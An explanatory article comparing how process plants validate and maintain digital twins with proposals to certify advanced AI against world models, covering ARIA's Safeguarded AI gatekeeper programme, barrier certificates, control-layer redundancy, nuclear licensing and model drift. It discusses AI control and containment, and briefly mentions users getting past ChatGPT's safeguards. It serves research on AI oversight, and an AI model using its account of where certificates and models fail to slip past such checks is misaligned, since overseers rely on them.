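# What process plant digital twins teach about certifying advanced AI against world models

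## What are plant digital twins and world-model certificates?

A process plant, such as an oil refinery or a chemical works, turns materials into products through physical and chemical steps, either continuously or in batches. The companies that run these plants, and power companies, whose stations contain much of the same equipment, have kept mathematical models of their plants for decades. Engineers use the models to size equipment, choose operating conditions, train operators and work out what a fault would do. A digital twin is a model of one particular plant that engineers update with data from the plant so that it continues to match.

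Some AI researchers have proposed a more demanding use for a model. They would let an advanced AI system act only where a proof shows that its actions are acceptably safe. Nobody can prove a theorem about the world itself, so the proof would be about a world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its environment. The resulting checkable evidence is called a certificate, and this family of proposals is called guaranteed safe AI. A certificate is only about as reliable as the world model behind it, and plant engineers have had to assess the reliability of models of physical systems year after year.

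### A distillation column and its model

A distillation column is a tall steel vessel that separates liquids by boiling point. In a column that separates benzene (which boils at 80 °C) from toluene (111 °C), the mixture enters partway up. A heat exchanger at the bottom, called the reboiler, uses steam to boil the liquid. The vapour rises through about forty perforated trays as liquid runs down. On each tray, a little toluene condenses out of the vapour and a little benzene boils out of the liquid. At the top, a water-cooled condenser turns the vapour back into liquid. Part of it returns to the column, and the rest leaves as nearly pure benzene.

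The core of the model is bookkeeping. Whatever enters a tray must either leave it or stay on it, so for the benzene on one tray

d(Mx)/dt = L_in·x_in + V_in·y_in − L_out·x − V_out·y

where M is the amount of liquid on the tray, L and V are the flows of liquid and vapour, and x and y are benzene's share of each. Toluene has an equation of the same form, and so does heat. Two more equations tie the composition of the vapour to that of the liquid at a given temperature and pressure, and another two require the shares to add up to one. That makes seven equations a tray, or 280 for the trays alone.

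The model also includes equations for the equipment. The condenser's is Q = U·A·ΔT, where Q is the heat removed, U is a heat-transfer coefficient, A is the area of the tubes, and ΔT is the temperature difference between the vapour and the cooling water. A handbook gives a range for U, but only measurements on this condenser give its actual value, which falls as dirt builds up on the tubes. Real trays also fall short of the ideal exchange between vapour and liquid, so engineers adjust an efficiency figure until the calculated temperatures match the measured ones. U and the tray efficiency are called fitted parameters. Nobody doubts the conservation of mass, so most of the error in a competent column model comes from the fitted parameters, the data on how the mixture boils, or something the modeller left out, such as air collecting in the condenser.

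A steady-state model sets the left-hand side of the balance to zero. It gives the temperatures, flows and purities at which the column will settle, which is enough for design and for finding the most profitable operating point. A dynamic model keeps the left-hand side and calculates how the column changes from minute to minute. It needs more information, including the volume of liquid each vessel holds, how fast the valves open and how the controllers behave. Many safety questions require a dynamic model, such as how high the pressure climbs in the ten minutes after the cooling water fails.

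Describing a real column is not enough to make either kind of model a digital twin. The simulation that a contractor ran before the column was built is a design model. It becomes a twin once engineers start feeding it the column's own flows and temperatures and refitting U and the tray efficiency as they change. Vendors use the term more loosely, sometimes for little more than a live display, so a claim about a "digital twin" is hard to interpret without knowing who updates the model, from which data and how often.

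### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the standard statement of the proposal in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that current testing finds failures without bounding them. For example, they note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Any inference from tests also assumes that conditions in use will resemble those in the test, and a powerful AI system is likely to change the conditions in which it is used.

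They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee made from three components. The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. Under the definition, the world model should also cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. For the column, the model would include a leaking tube, a failed pump and an operator opening the wrong valve.

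A world model allows a proof to cover the world outside the software. Without one, a verifier can show that a controller never commands more than a set amount of steam, which is a fact about the controller's inputs and outputs. To show that the pressure stays below a limit, the verifier needs a model of how steam affects pressure.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. The right side of the table below applies their scale to the benzene column.

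| Level | World model | What it might be for the column |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | A controller trained on old operating logs |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts the next pressure from the logs |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test against human-made models | Learned candidate models, tested for whether they give due weight to the textbook equations |
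| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that domain experts have fully audited | The column equations with stated uncertainties, which engineers have checked throughout |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | The column equations plus a proof that they cover everything the real physics permits |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that steam demand never exceeds its cap, whatever the column does |

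A learned simulator is at level 1 by definition. An engineered plant model is harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues write that models engineers build by hand, as for aircraft controllers, would reach level 4 or 5, which looks generous by their own definitions. Level 5 has no world model at all. Level 4 requires a sound abstraction, meaning that the model must allow every course of events that is physically possible, so that if no path in the model leads to disaster, no real path does either. An ordinary column model comes with no proof that it is sound. It predicts a single path from a fitted U and a fitted efficiency, and the real column follows a path somewhere nearby. With realistic error ranges on its parameters and a thorough audit, it would fit level 3. Most plants run it with one best value for each parameter, which leaves it a little short of level 3, though its equations are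 far easier to inspect than a neural network's weights.

The paper has similar scales for specifications and verifiers. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7. A pressure limit is an easy case at level 3, because it is a hand-written rule for one tractable property. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a formal definition of harm and a very detailed model of the people who take the advice. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can quantify how much of the space of possibilities it has yet to cover. Level 9 verifiers produce a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof that failure cannot happen in the model counts as a bound of zero.

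### What a certificate for the column would state

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, describes the typical form of such a claim. If a system's state meets one condition at one time, then the probability that it meets another condition at a later time lies within a stated range. For the column, with invented numbers, a certificate might state that, according to this version of the model, the probability that this controller takes the top pressure above 1.5 bar in the next 24 hours is at most one in a million, for any starting state in the normal operating range and any feed that is 40 to 60 per cent benzene.

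One of the proof methods on Dalrymple's list, the barrier certificate, makes plain where the model enters. Write x for the state of the column (all its temperatures, compositions and pressures), u(x) for the controller's response to that state, and d for disturbances such as a change of feed. The model is a function f that gives the rate of change of x. The prover looks for another function b(x) with these properties:

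- b(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state;
- b(x) > 0 wherever the pressure is above 1.5 bar;
- ∇b(x)·f(x, u(x), d) ≤ 0 for every state and every permitted disturbance, so that b never rises as the column runs.

A quantity that starts at or below zero and never rises cannot become positive, so the pressure never passes 1.5 bar. Much of the idea's appeal is that an untrusted AI system can search for b, which may take enormous effort, while a small, trusted program can check b by confirming the inequalities. But only the third inequality involves the column's behaviour, and it uses the model f when we would like it to use the behaviour of the real column.

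Suppose the model has U at 800 watts per square metre per degree, a condenser area of 100 square metres and cooling water that averages 30 °C. Vapour condensing at 80 °C then releases 800 × 100 × 50 watts, or 4 megawatts. If the reboiler puts in 4 megawatts, the column sits at about 1 bar, well inside the limit. But if dirt on the tubes lowers the real U to 600, the temperature difference must grow from 50 to about 67 degrees to remove the same heat. The vapour then has to condense near 97 °C, which for benzene requires a pressure of about 1.6 bar. That puts the column over its limit, even though every line of the proof is still correct. A controller that reads the pressure gauge might bring the pressure back down by cutting the steam, but the certificate would not have helped it do so.

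Researchers have already produced certificates of roughly this sort for small systems. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on synthetic data to choose antibiotic doses as a clinician would. They then verified a property of the network which implies that automated dosing never exceeds the boundary above the therapeutic range, over an unlimited time horizon. This implication depends on a model of how the body clears the drug. If a patient's kidneys fail midway through treatment, the proof still applies only if the model accounts for that change.

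### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million programme is the largest publicly documented attempt to turn the proposal into working tools. David "davidad" Dalrymple, the position paper's joint first author, published the programme's thesis in February 2024 as its director. The central idea was a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the real-world consequences of what an autonomous agent would do and keeps the agent within agreed limits. Frontier models would help experts write an auditable model of the agent's environment, aiming for levels 2 to 4 on the scale above. Other frontier models would search for proofs. Further training would turn a frontier model into a controller simple enough to verify, and a more cautious backup controller would take over when verification failed.

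Dalrymple also had a political aim. He wanted a demonstration in one narrow field, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, to persuade scientists that AI with quantitative guarantees was feasible. Given that consensus, the major players might find it rational to agree to use superhuman AI only inside such systems, provided the work took less than 15 years and earned more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI would earn in that time. Suitable fields had to be well understood and predictable in principle, and to lack trustworthy automation but have an existing controller to improve on. A distillation column meets most of those criteria very well, but the list of fields under exploration, which included electricity dispatch, mobile networks and clinical trials, did not include process plants.

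A call for applications from ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million for a first phase and promised £8.4 million for a second. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams were working on the applications strand by April 2025. The programme also took on 22 theory projects to design languages for writing models, specifications and certificates, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page on funded work. ARIA (2025) planned to grant £18 million to one organisation for the machine-learning strand.

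ARIA never awarded that grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the grant was meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen. The agency stopped the selection shortly before the submission deadline. It then also dropped the second phase of applications, which was meant for cyber-physical systems, in which software acts on physical equipment. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became director.

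In version 2.0 of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million into an open-source toolkit that would let fleets of AI agents write models and proofs and let people audit them. Ammann also wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and that the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. This is a considerable retreat from the 2024 plan, under which certification was a condition on which the world might agree to deploy powerful AI. Under the 2026 plan, it is a useful technology that people may adopt where they want it.

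The new plan starts with cybersecurity, which is urgent because AI has made attackers more capable. It also has a precedent in HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified software withstood sustained attack by expert testers, even aboard a helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The plan then moves to physical systems as the tools mature, and Ammann's example applications now include industrial process control and water and wastewater operations.

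By late November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page listed eight cybersecurity projects with a total of £22 million in funding, including work on containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android phones. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page has a further call for verified security software, with proposals accepted on a rolling basis. The first-phase application projects are continuing to their planned end dates. One is a project between the drug company AstraZeneca and the University of Birmingham, whose *Safeguarded AI TA3* entry lists it as running until November 2027, about when the whole programme is due to finish.

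Starting with software postpones the problem that matters most for a plant, which is keeping the model accurate. A proof about a program needs a model of the processor, which engineers built to a written design, but no written design describes a condenser after it has fouled. Even in software, attackers can exploit differences between the model and the real system, and Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems that were broken through the physical properties of their hardware. If the eight projects succeed, they will be good evidence that AI can produce proofs at scale, but much weaker evidence that anyone can keep a model of a physical system accurate enough for a proof to be useful.

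The process industries have decades of experience with that question, while certified AI has almost none. Plant engineers have depended on models of physical systems while those systems aged, changed feedstock and lost sensors, and a wrong model could lose money and sometimes lives. They worked under favourable conditions: known physics, a fenced site, thousands of instruments and staff whose job was to look after the model. Where models still went wrong, we should expect a certificate for an AI system in a less orderly setting to have the same trouble or worse, unless the system's makers have a remedy that the plants lacked. The evidence is indirect, because plants seldom rely on a model alone for safety and hardly ever on a proof. It is most relevant to the part of the proposal that a proof cannot check, which is whether the model matches the physical system it describes.

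## Do process plants rely on simulators to prove safety?

Process plants mostly do not rely on simulators to prove safety. Engineers use models to decide how to build and run a plant, then use measurements to correct the models' errors and separate equipment to contain whatever the corrections miss. The closest examples of certification by model are emergency relief systems, which some companies now size by simulation, and nuclear reactors, which regulators license based on calculations of accidents that nobody could stage on a working reactor.

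### What happens when a plant model is wrong

An error in a design model usually costs money. If a contractor overestimates the tray efficiency of the benzene column, the column will have too few trays and produce benzene that is less pure than promised. The owner finds out soon after start-up, when the laboratory tests the product. Designers commonly add a few spare trays to allow for such errors.

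Errors in training simulators can go unnoticed for longer. According to *Unpicking Oversimplification* (Firth, 2016), a paper on refinery relief systems, dynamic simulation began largely as a tool for designing single units and training operators. Experienced operators soon notice if a simulator gets an ordinary start-up wrong, but if it gets a rare emergency wrong, they may learn the wrong response and not discover the mistake until the emergency happens. This is one reason regulators set accuracy requirements for the simulators used in licensing nuclear operators.

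Models also help run the plant from hour to hour. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) describes a hierarchy of controls. At the bottom, basic controllers adjust the valves every second, each holding one flow, temperature, pressure or level at its set point. About once a minute, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of how the variables affect one another to choose new set points for many basic controllers together. Above that, roughly every hour, real-time optimisation (RTO) refits a steady-state model to current data and computes the most profitable operating point.

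A wrong RTO model sets a target that earns less than it should, but the layers below still hold the column within its limits. The error therefore shows up in the accounts, where it may go unnoticed. A wrong MPC model makes purities and pressures wander, and the instruments show this within minutes or hours. If control becomes bad enough, operators can switch MPC off. Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou note in *MPC*, a review of industrial practice, that modern control systems can then fall back on a different arrangement of basic controllers.

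Safety analysis is different because it concerns conditions the plant tries to avoid. Suppose a model understates how high the pressure in a column will climb after a loss of cooling water. The column may run well for twenty years with that error in its safety file, and the first measurement to contradict the model will come during the accident. An error in the world model behind an AI system's safety certificate could likewise go undetected until an accident.

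### Why feedback tolerates a poor model

A small example shows how much model error MPC can tolerate. Suppose a plant with input u has output y = 2u, but the controller's model is y = 1.5u. To reach a target output of 6, the controller solves 1.5u = 6 and sets u to 4, but the plant produces 8.

The controller now measures 8 where it predicted 6, so it adds the difference of 2 to its next prediction. It solves 1.5u + 2 = 6, sets u to 2.67 and gets 5.33. Darby and colleagues describe this as the original form of MPC correction, and it was still in wide use when they wrote. Repeating it brings the output steadily closer to the target, although the model never improves:

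| Move | Correction added to the prediction | Input u | Plant output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 3.11 | 6.22 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.96 | 5.93 |

Each move leaves an error one third the size of the last, on the opposite side of the target. In general, if the plant multiplies its input by g and the model multiplies it by m, each move multiplies the error by 1 − g/m, so the error shrinks toward zero for any g between zero and 2m. Industrial MPC handles many variables and delays, but it also measures the plant after each move. Qin and Badgwell explain that the controller plans a whole sequence of moves, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new measurement.

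This tolerance has limits. If g is more than twice m, the swings grow. If the model has the direction of the response wrong, the controller pushes the output further from the target at every move. Darby and colleagues warn that engineers cannot simply tune a controller to make up for a poor model. Testing the plant and fitting the model often take more than half the time on an MPC project.

Now suppose someone had certified, before the first move, that the move would keep y below 7. The model predicted 6, so the proof would have succeeded, but the plant went to 8 and the certificate would have been false. The later corrections don't help, because the proof had to be right before there was anything to measure. If 7 is the pressure at which a vessel bursts, the first move bursts it before any correction can be made.

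A more cautious controller could have been certified. If the controller starts from u = 0 and makes only half of each change it calculates, the outputs are 4, 5.33 and 5.78, approaching 6 from below. (Industrial controllers do something similar. Qin and Badgwell note that penalising large moves gives some robustness to model error.) This controller keeps y below 7 for any g between 0 and 3.5, so a proof needs good evidence that g is below 3.5 rather than an accurate model. That evidence has to come from the plant.

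### Protection layers

Plants also have safeguards, which engineers call protection layers, for when control fails. If the pressure in the benzene column keeps rising, an alarm alerts the operator. At a higher pressure, an automatic trip with its own sensor, logic unit and valve shuts off the steam. If the pressure rises further, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and sends vapour to a flare, a tall stack that burns it. Neither the trip nor the relief valve uses the MPC model, so an error in that model cannot stop them from working.

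Under IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, engineers may count the normal control system as a protection layer, but they can claim that it reduces the risk by a factor of at most 10, according to a podcast episode from Kenexis, a process safety consultancy. In effect, they must assume that the control system fails at least one time in ten when the plant needs it.

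Suppose the cooling fails once in ten years. With full credit for normal control, the controllers fail to contain the pressure once in a hundred years. If the trip fails one time in a hundred, and so does the relief valve, a dangerous overpressure happens about once in a million years. No single layer has to be especially reliable, but the layers must fail independently for this multiplication to work. The standard therefore limits the normal control system to two roles in any one accident scenario and requires engineers to look for causes that could disable several layers together. Kenexis's Ed Marszal says a control system's hot standby does not count as redundancy. A standby that runs the same program on the same measurements will make the same mistake, as would two AI systems that check a plan against the same world model.

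The limit of 10 also allows for faulty hardware, software and maintenance, so it is not an estimate of model error. Even so, it permits a much weaker claim than a certificate that relies on a model to put the chance of failure at one in a million.

A refinery that has used MPC for twenty years without a serious accident provides only weak evidence that its model could have guaranteed safety by itself, because measurements continually corrected the model, and trips and relief valves served as backup. Failures are more informative because they happened despite those corrections and backups. The successes are more relevant to designs with a backup controller, such as ARIA's 2024 plan, than to a system whose only safeguard is a safety proof.

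### Sizing relief systems by simulation

A relief valve contains no model, but someone has to calculate the size it needs. If that calculation is badly wrong, there may be no further layer of protection to make up for the error.

The conventional method uses pessimistic assumptions. For the benzene column, an engineer might assume that the condenser stops completely while the reboiler keeps supplying its full 4 megawatts. That would boil off about 10 kilograms of benzene a second, all of which would have to leave through the valve. But the boiling point rises with the pressure, so the temperature difference between the steam and the benzene shrinks and less heat gets through. A dynamic simulation can account for this and may justify a smaller valve.

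The usual standard for these systems is API 521, which the American Petroleum Institute describes as guidance, recommendations and alternatives. Firth writes that the 2014 edition accepts dynamic simulation for both single relief valves and the flare system they share. For single valves, it adds a few warnings against relying on a simulation without fully understanding the system. It covers flare systems in one paragraph. According to Firth, engineers must largely define good practice for themselves, including how closely the model should match the plant and how much margin to add.

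Companies often turn to simulation when meeting the conventional calculation has become expensive. According to *A Realistic Approach to Relief Header and Flare System Design* (2015), designers of most existing systems gave little or no credit to other safeguards, and after years of expansion the systems usually fail the same conservative calculation. The owner can then build a bigger flare or find a less conservative calculation, and because the second option is much cheaper, the model deserves close scrutiny.

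Firth's own case is the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, which dated from 1973 and had expanded several times without matching changes to its flares. The British safety regulator questioned whether the flares could cope with a further expansion. Firth's firm simulated most of the refinery and compared the results with hourly data from several years of operation. The comparison revealed errors in the plant's records, such as a bypass valve that had stood open for a long time and pumps with different impellers from those on file.

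The team added margin through its choice of scenarios. Each began with a fault, such as a power failure, and usually included a second that could have gone unnoticed for months, such as a seized valve. Operators took no action for at least 30 minutes, unless the plant settled sooner. In one severe case, losing half the site's power opened nine relief devices across four units, and the pressure in the shared flare pipe rose too high for two of the relief valves to work safely. The team found that 6 per cent of relief devices were too small and made more than 100 recommendations. It concluded that the refinery could keep its existing flare pipe if those recommendations were carried out.

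It also showed that pessimistic assumptions can be hard to choose. In one scenario, gas from a high-pressure vessel blows through into a low-pressure one. If both vessels start with a lot of liquid, the low-pressure vessel fills up before the gas arrives, and its relief valve has to pass a mixture of gas and liquid, a much larger load than gas alone. For accidents that affect the whole site, Firth argues that freezing every controller in place is as likely to make the simulated accident milder as worse. Engineers therefore can't ensure that a complicated model errs on the safe side by choosing the worst value for each assumption, because they may have to run the model to find out which value is worst.

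The evidence for the accident predictions is the weak point. The team matched the model to normal operation, then used it to predict events far outside that range. The simulation did show a plausible way that a past power failure at the refinery could have sent liquid to the flare. That is encouraging, but it is easier to explain a known event than to predict a new one.

### Nuclear licensing

Nuclear regulators have gone much further in deciding what a safety calculation must prove. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the coolant escapes and the fuel heats up, and emergency pumps must refill the core before the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, fail. The American rule, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (title 10, section 50.46 of the federal code, online in the eCFR), gives the main limit: "The calculated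 maximum fuel element cladding temperature shall not exceed 2200 °F" (1204 °C). Calculated oxidation may consume no more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness. This is very like a certificate, since the legal test is a result in a model. The applicant must calculate the effects of enough breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to be confident of having included the worst.

An applicant can meet the rule in two ways. The older way is to use a model with the features prescribed in Appendix K, which have a safety margin built in. For example, the modeller must assume 20 per cent more heat from radioactive decay than a 1971 standard gives. The other way, allowed since 1988, is to use a realistic model. The applicant must then compare the model with relevant experiments, estimate the uncertainty in the method and its inputs, and show a high probability of staying within the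 limits. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, by Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, sets out a procedure for this. It covers whether the computer code applies to the reactor and accident in question, whether results from small test rigs hold at full scale, and how uncertain the answer is.

Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have accepted 95 per cent as a high enough probability. This figure applies only after a pipe has broken, which is very unlikely, and the reactor also has a containment building. The model therefore has to support only a claim that the chance of failure is at most one in twenty, and other evidence supports the rest of the safety case. An AI certificate that relied on its model alone to claim a one-in-a-million chance would need far stronger evidence that the model was right.

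The duty to examine the model continues after licensing. At least once a year, a company must report any error that affects the calculated temperature. If the effect exceeds 50 °F (28 °C), it must report within 30 days. Errors add up regardless of direction, so errors of +30 °F and −30 °F count as 60 °F. If the corrected result breaks a limit, the company must propose immediate steps to comply.

The rule's deliberate pessimism, though chosen for other reasons, covered an effect that nobody knew about when the limits were set in 1974. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, recounts how experiments in the early 1980s revealed that used fuel could crumble during such an accident and settle where the cladding had swollen, which concentrates the heat. The NRC found that the pessimism in Appendix K more than made up for the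 extra heat. It dropped the issue in 1995, partly because it expected the newer, realistic models to include the effect. A realistic model has less of this accidental protection, because its stated uncertainty covers only the effects that its makers know about.

Later research found that the limits were flawed. They were meant to keep the cladding from becoming brittle and shattering, but cladding absorbs hydrogen during normal operation, which makes it embrittle faster in an accident. The NRC now accepts that cladding may not always stay ductile even when a plant meets both limits. Because the mistake was in the safety specification, even a perfect model of the reactor would not have revealed it to anyone who checked only temperature and oxidation. The NRC checks safety at the affected plants each year and has proposed a voluntary alternative rule that addresses the problem.

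The same proposal would change how the NRC oversees models. At present, a company generally needs approval before changing a method in its safety report, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. The NRC argues that this discourages companies from adopting better models. Under the proposal, it would approve a company's programme for testing a method and measuring its uncertainty, and the company could then make changes under that programme without asking each time. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, wanted the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of late October, the NRC had completed only one major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order, and it was narrower. *Rule to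 Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that this change lets applicants reuse evidence from government demonstration reactors.

A regulator of certified AI would face the same choice, but the world models would probably change far more often than a reactor's models do. If the regulator had to approve every version, the certificate could end up tied to an outdated model. The regulator could instead approve only the developer's process, but then the developer would judge whether each new model was good enough.

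## What does it take to keep a plant model accurate?

To keep a plant model accurate, skilled engineers have to keep monitoring its errors and occasionally disturb the plant on purpose to measure how it now responds. Many companies have let this work lapse, often when it would have paid for itself. American nuclear plants are an exception, because the regulator requires them to keep their training simulators matched to the real plant.

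### How a correct model becomes wrong

Even if the model of the benzene column matches the column perfectly when engineers finish it, the column will change while the model's equations stay the same. This growing mismatch is called drift. The table lists its usual causes, with rough timescales that vary a good deal from plant to plant.

| Change | Example | Rough timescale | Does refitting the parameters help? |
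|---|---|---|---|
| Fouling | Dirt on the condenser tubes lowers U | Weeks to years | Usually |
| Catalyst ageing | A reactor upstream converts less of its feed | Months to years | Usually, unless new side reactions become important |
| Feed change | More toluene arrives, or a new impurity | Hours to days | Not if the model leaves out the new substance |
| Sensor error | A thermometer reads three degrees high | Months if gradual, seconds if the sensor fails | No, because the model would then match a false reading |
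| Retuned controller | A temperature loop reaches its set point faster | Minutes | Yes, but only with new data on how the plant responds |
| Modified equipment | A contractor installs different trays | Overnight, often during a shutdown years after the last one | Often not, because the equations need changing |

Retuning a controller is the least obvious change that can make a plant model inaccurate. An MPC model describes how the purity responds when MPC changes the set point of a temperature controller, so it includes the speed of that controller as well as the behavior of the column. If a technician makes the controller faster, the MPC model becomes wrong, even though the column is unchanged and the technician has done a good job. Kano and Ogawa's *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan* describes a project at a Mitsubishi Chemical plant in which engineers retuned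 112 controllers in 12 days. Any MPC model fitted before the project would have needed checking afterwards.

MPC can also cause its own mismatch. Engineers usually fit the model around the plant's current operating point, but once they switch the controller on, it moves the plant towards a more profitable point where the model may fit less well. Pannocchia, Bottai and De Luca (2013), in *Application of a Method to Diagnose the Source of Performance Degradation*, call this frequent in industry. A change in the market can have the same effect. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) gives the example of a plant that once sold everything it could make and now has to run at lower rates and save costs. The plant then reaches different limits, and the controller starts to depend on parts of its model that hardly mattered before. An AI system that was good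 at changing its surroundings could similarly move them into conditions that its world model fits less well.

Most chemical processes do not change very quickly or often, so their models have less need for fast automatic updating, according to *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, a 2015 review by Forbes, Patwardhan and other engineers at Honeywell, Saudi Aramco and the University of British Columbia.

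### What refitting can and cannot fix

When dirt lowers the condenser's heat transfer coefficient, U, from 800 to 600, the equation Q = U·A·ΔT still holds. An engineer who knows the heat load and the temperatures can calculate the new U, and the model works again.

Suppose the tubes are clean but air has leaked into the condenser and adds 0.3 bar of pressure. Benzene still condenses at 80 °C, but the gauge reads 1.3 bar. The model doesn't include air, so at 1.3 bar it calculates that benzene condenses at about 88 °C. No value of U can make the model match both the thermometer and the pressure gauge, so the engineer can tell that something is missing from the equations. But if the engineer fits the model to the pressure gauge alone, lowering U to about 690 gives a perfect match. The low U wrongly suggests that the tubes are dirty, so cleaning them won't solve the problem, and the model's predictions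 will go wrong again as more air leaks in.

Engineers therefore can't tell from a good fit alone whether they have corrected the right thing. They need more independent measurements than adjustable parameters, and instruments they can trust. Kano and Ogawa note that companies generally blame the model when it disagrees with an analyser, although sometimes the cause is a fault in the analyser, such as a blocked sampling line.

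Kano and Ogawa also report a case in which frequent refitting wasn't enough. At a Showa Denko ethylene plant, the laboratory usually measured the concentration of aromatic compounds in a gasoline stream once a day. Engineers wanted a soft sensor, a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from easily measured ones, in this case eight readings from the column and a furnace temperature. They tried two methods on 300 days of data. One adjusted a single statistical model every day with the new laboratory result. After about day 100, when a compressor's pressure changed, this model's estimates were persistently off. The other built a new model for each estimate, using past periods when the measurements had varied together in a similar way. Its typical error was 0.90 percentage points, compared with 1.33 for the daily updates.

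The second method needs a history that includes similar conditions, so it would be of little use in a state the plant had never been in. The first method also has a problem when the plant runs steadily for a long time, because the model adapts to that narrow range of conditions and becomes less accurate outside it. Updating can then improve everyday predictions but worsen predictions for the unusual conditions that matter most to safety.

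### How well companies maintain their models

The best survey evidence comes from Japan, where member companies of an industrial and academic committee told Kano and Ogawa in 2009 about 439 soft sensors and 305 MPC applications. The most common problem with soft sensors was loss of accuracy as the process changed, at 29 per cent of answers, followed by the burden of collecting data, at 22 per cent. Poor accuracy from the start made up only 7 per cent. On maintaining MPC, 44 per cent named the difficulty of passing on engineering know-how, and 33 per cent named responding to a decline in performance.

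These percentages count complaints, so they don't measure how many models failed. The sample was also small, with only about 20 respondents answering the survey's questions on control methods. Only 25 of the 439 soft sensors were physical models. Nearly all the others were statistical fits, which we have less reason to trust than the column's balance equations when conditions change. But the problem persisted. *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries* (Kano and Fujiwara, 2013) again put process changes first among the practical issues that users reported, and concluded that a maintenance-free soft sensor still needed further research.

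The nearest thing to a measurement of how much benefit companies lose is uptime, the share of the time that a controller is switched on. The Oil & Gas Journal article cites a Shell survey that found average uptime of 86 per cent and a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon that found 77 per cent. These figures may be too favourable, because operators can leave MPC on but narrow its limits until it has almost no room to act. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008), by two employees of a company that sells monitoring software, recommends measuring how much freedom the controller has left as well as whether it is on.

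Practitioners also cite far more alarming figures, but these are estimates with a doubtful history. The 2006 article estimated that 25 per cent of MPC applications fail within months and that 40 per cent fail within about three years for lack of support and monitoring. Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) states that about 65 per cent of unmaintained projects are switched off in their second and third years. (APC, or advanced process control, is the industry's term for MPC and related methods.) For this it cites the 2006 article, a private communication and a 2008 consultancy report. The 65 per cent may be the sum of the 2006 article's 25 and 40 per cent. A conference abstract, *Advanced Process Control Capital Investment* (2020), then states that more than 65 per cent reach zero performance after 18 to 24 months. The claim has become more severe as it has been repeated,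 with no sign of a new count to support it.

Estimates of lost value are no firmer. According to the 2006 article, controllers commonly lose half their original value within three years. Honeywell Process Solutions' *How to cut your advanced process control costs* (2019) cites an unnamed survey of users in which benefits fell by 30 to 50 per cent on average within three years, but Honeywell was advertising a remedy. An Oklahoma State University dissertation, *Advanced process control maintenance capital project management and continuous improvement*, gives a reported lifespan of 18 to 48 months for these projects, while the process units they control last 20 to 30 years. It seems safe to conclude that neglected controllers often lose much of their value within a few years. Nobody appears to know the share of them that companies abandon, and public figures from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find.

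Staffing figures are also sparse. Forbes and colleagues report that Saudi Aramco maintains more than 100 MPC applications at 20 facilities, with a small group of specialists overseeing engineers at each site. The 2006 article describes engineers who each look after several applications alongside other duties, and maintenance workers who are each responsible for several hundred basic controllers. Mitsubishi Chemical's Mizushima plant had 54 linear MPC applications and 5,006 basic control loops. A sticking valve in one of those loops can look like an error in the MPC model above it.

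Companies that take upkeep seriously make it routine. At Saudi Aramco, site staff check every day or week whether the controllers are on and free to act. Specialists review model quality every month or quarter, and managers see figures on use and financial benefit every three to six months. Forbes and colleagues found clearly better use of MPC at sites where operators had basic training and talked regularly with the engineers. Moreira, Neumann and Oliveira, in *Why Some APC Applications Lose Performance Over Time*, describe a similar programme for 11 polymer lines at seven sites of the Brazilian company Braskem, with daily checks, monthly meetings, and an audit and training every year. The causes of lost performance they list include new product recipes that made models obsolete and operators who kept a controller off because they didn't know why someone else had switched it off. Neither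 account gives figures from before and after, so we can't tell how much the work achieves.

### Finding the error and fitting a new model

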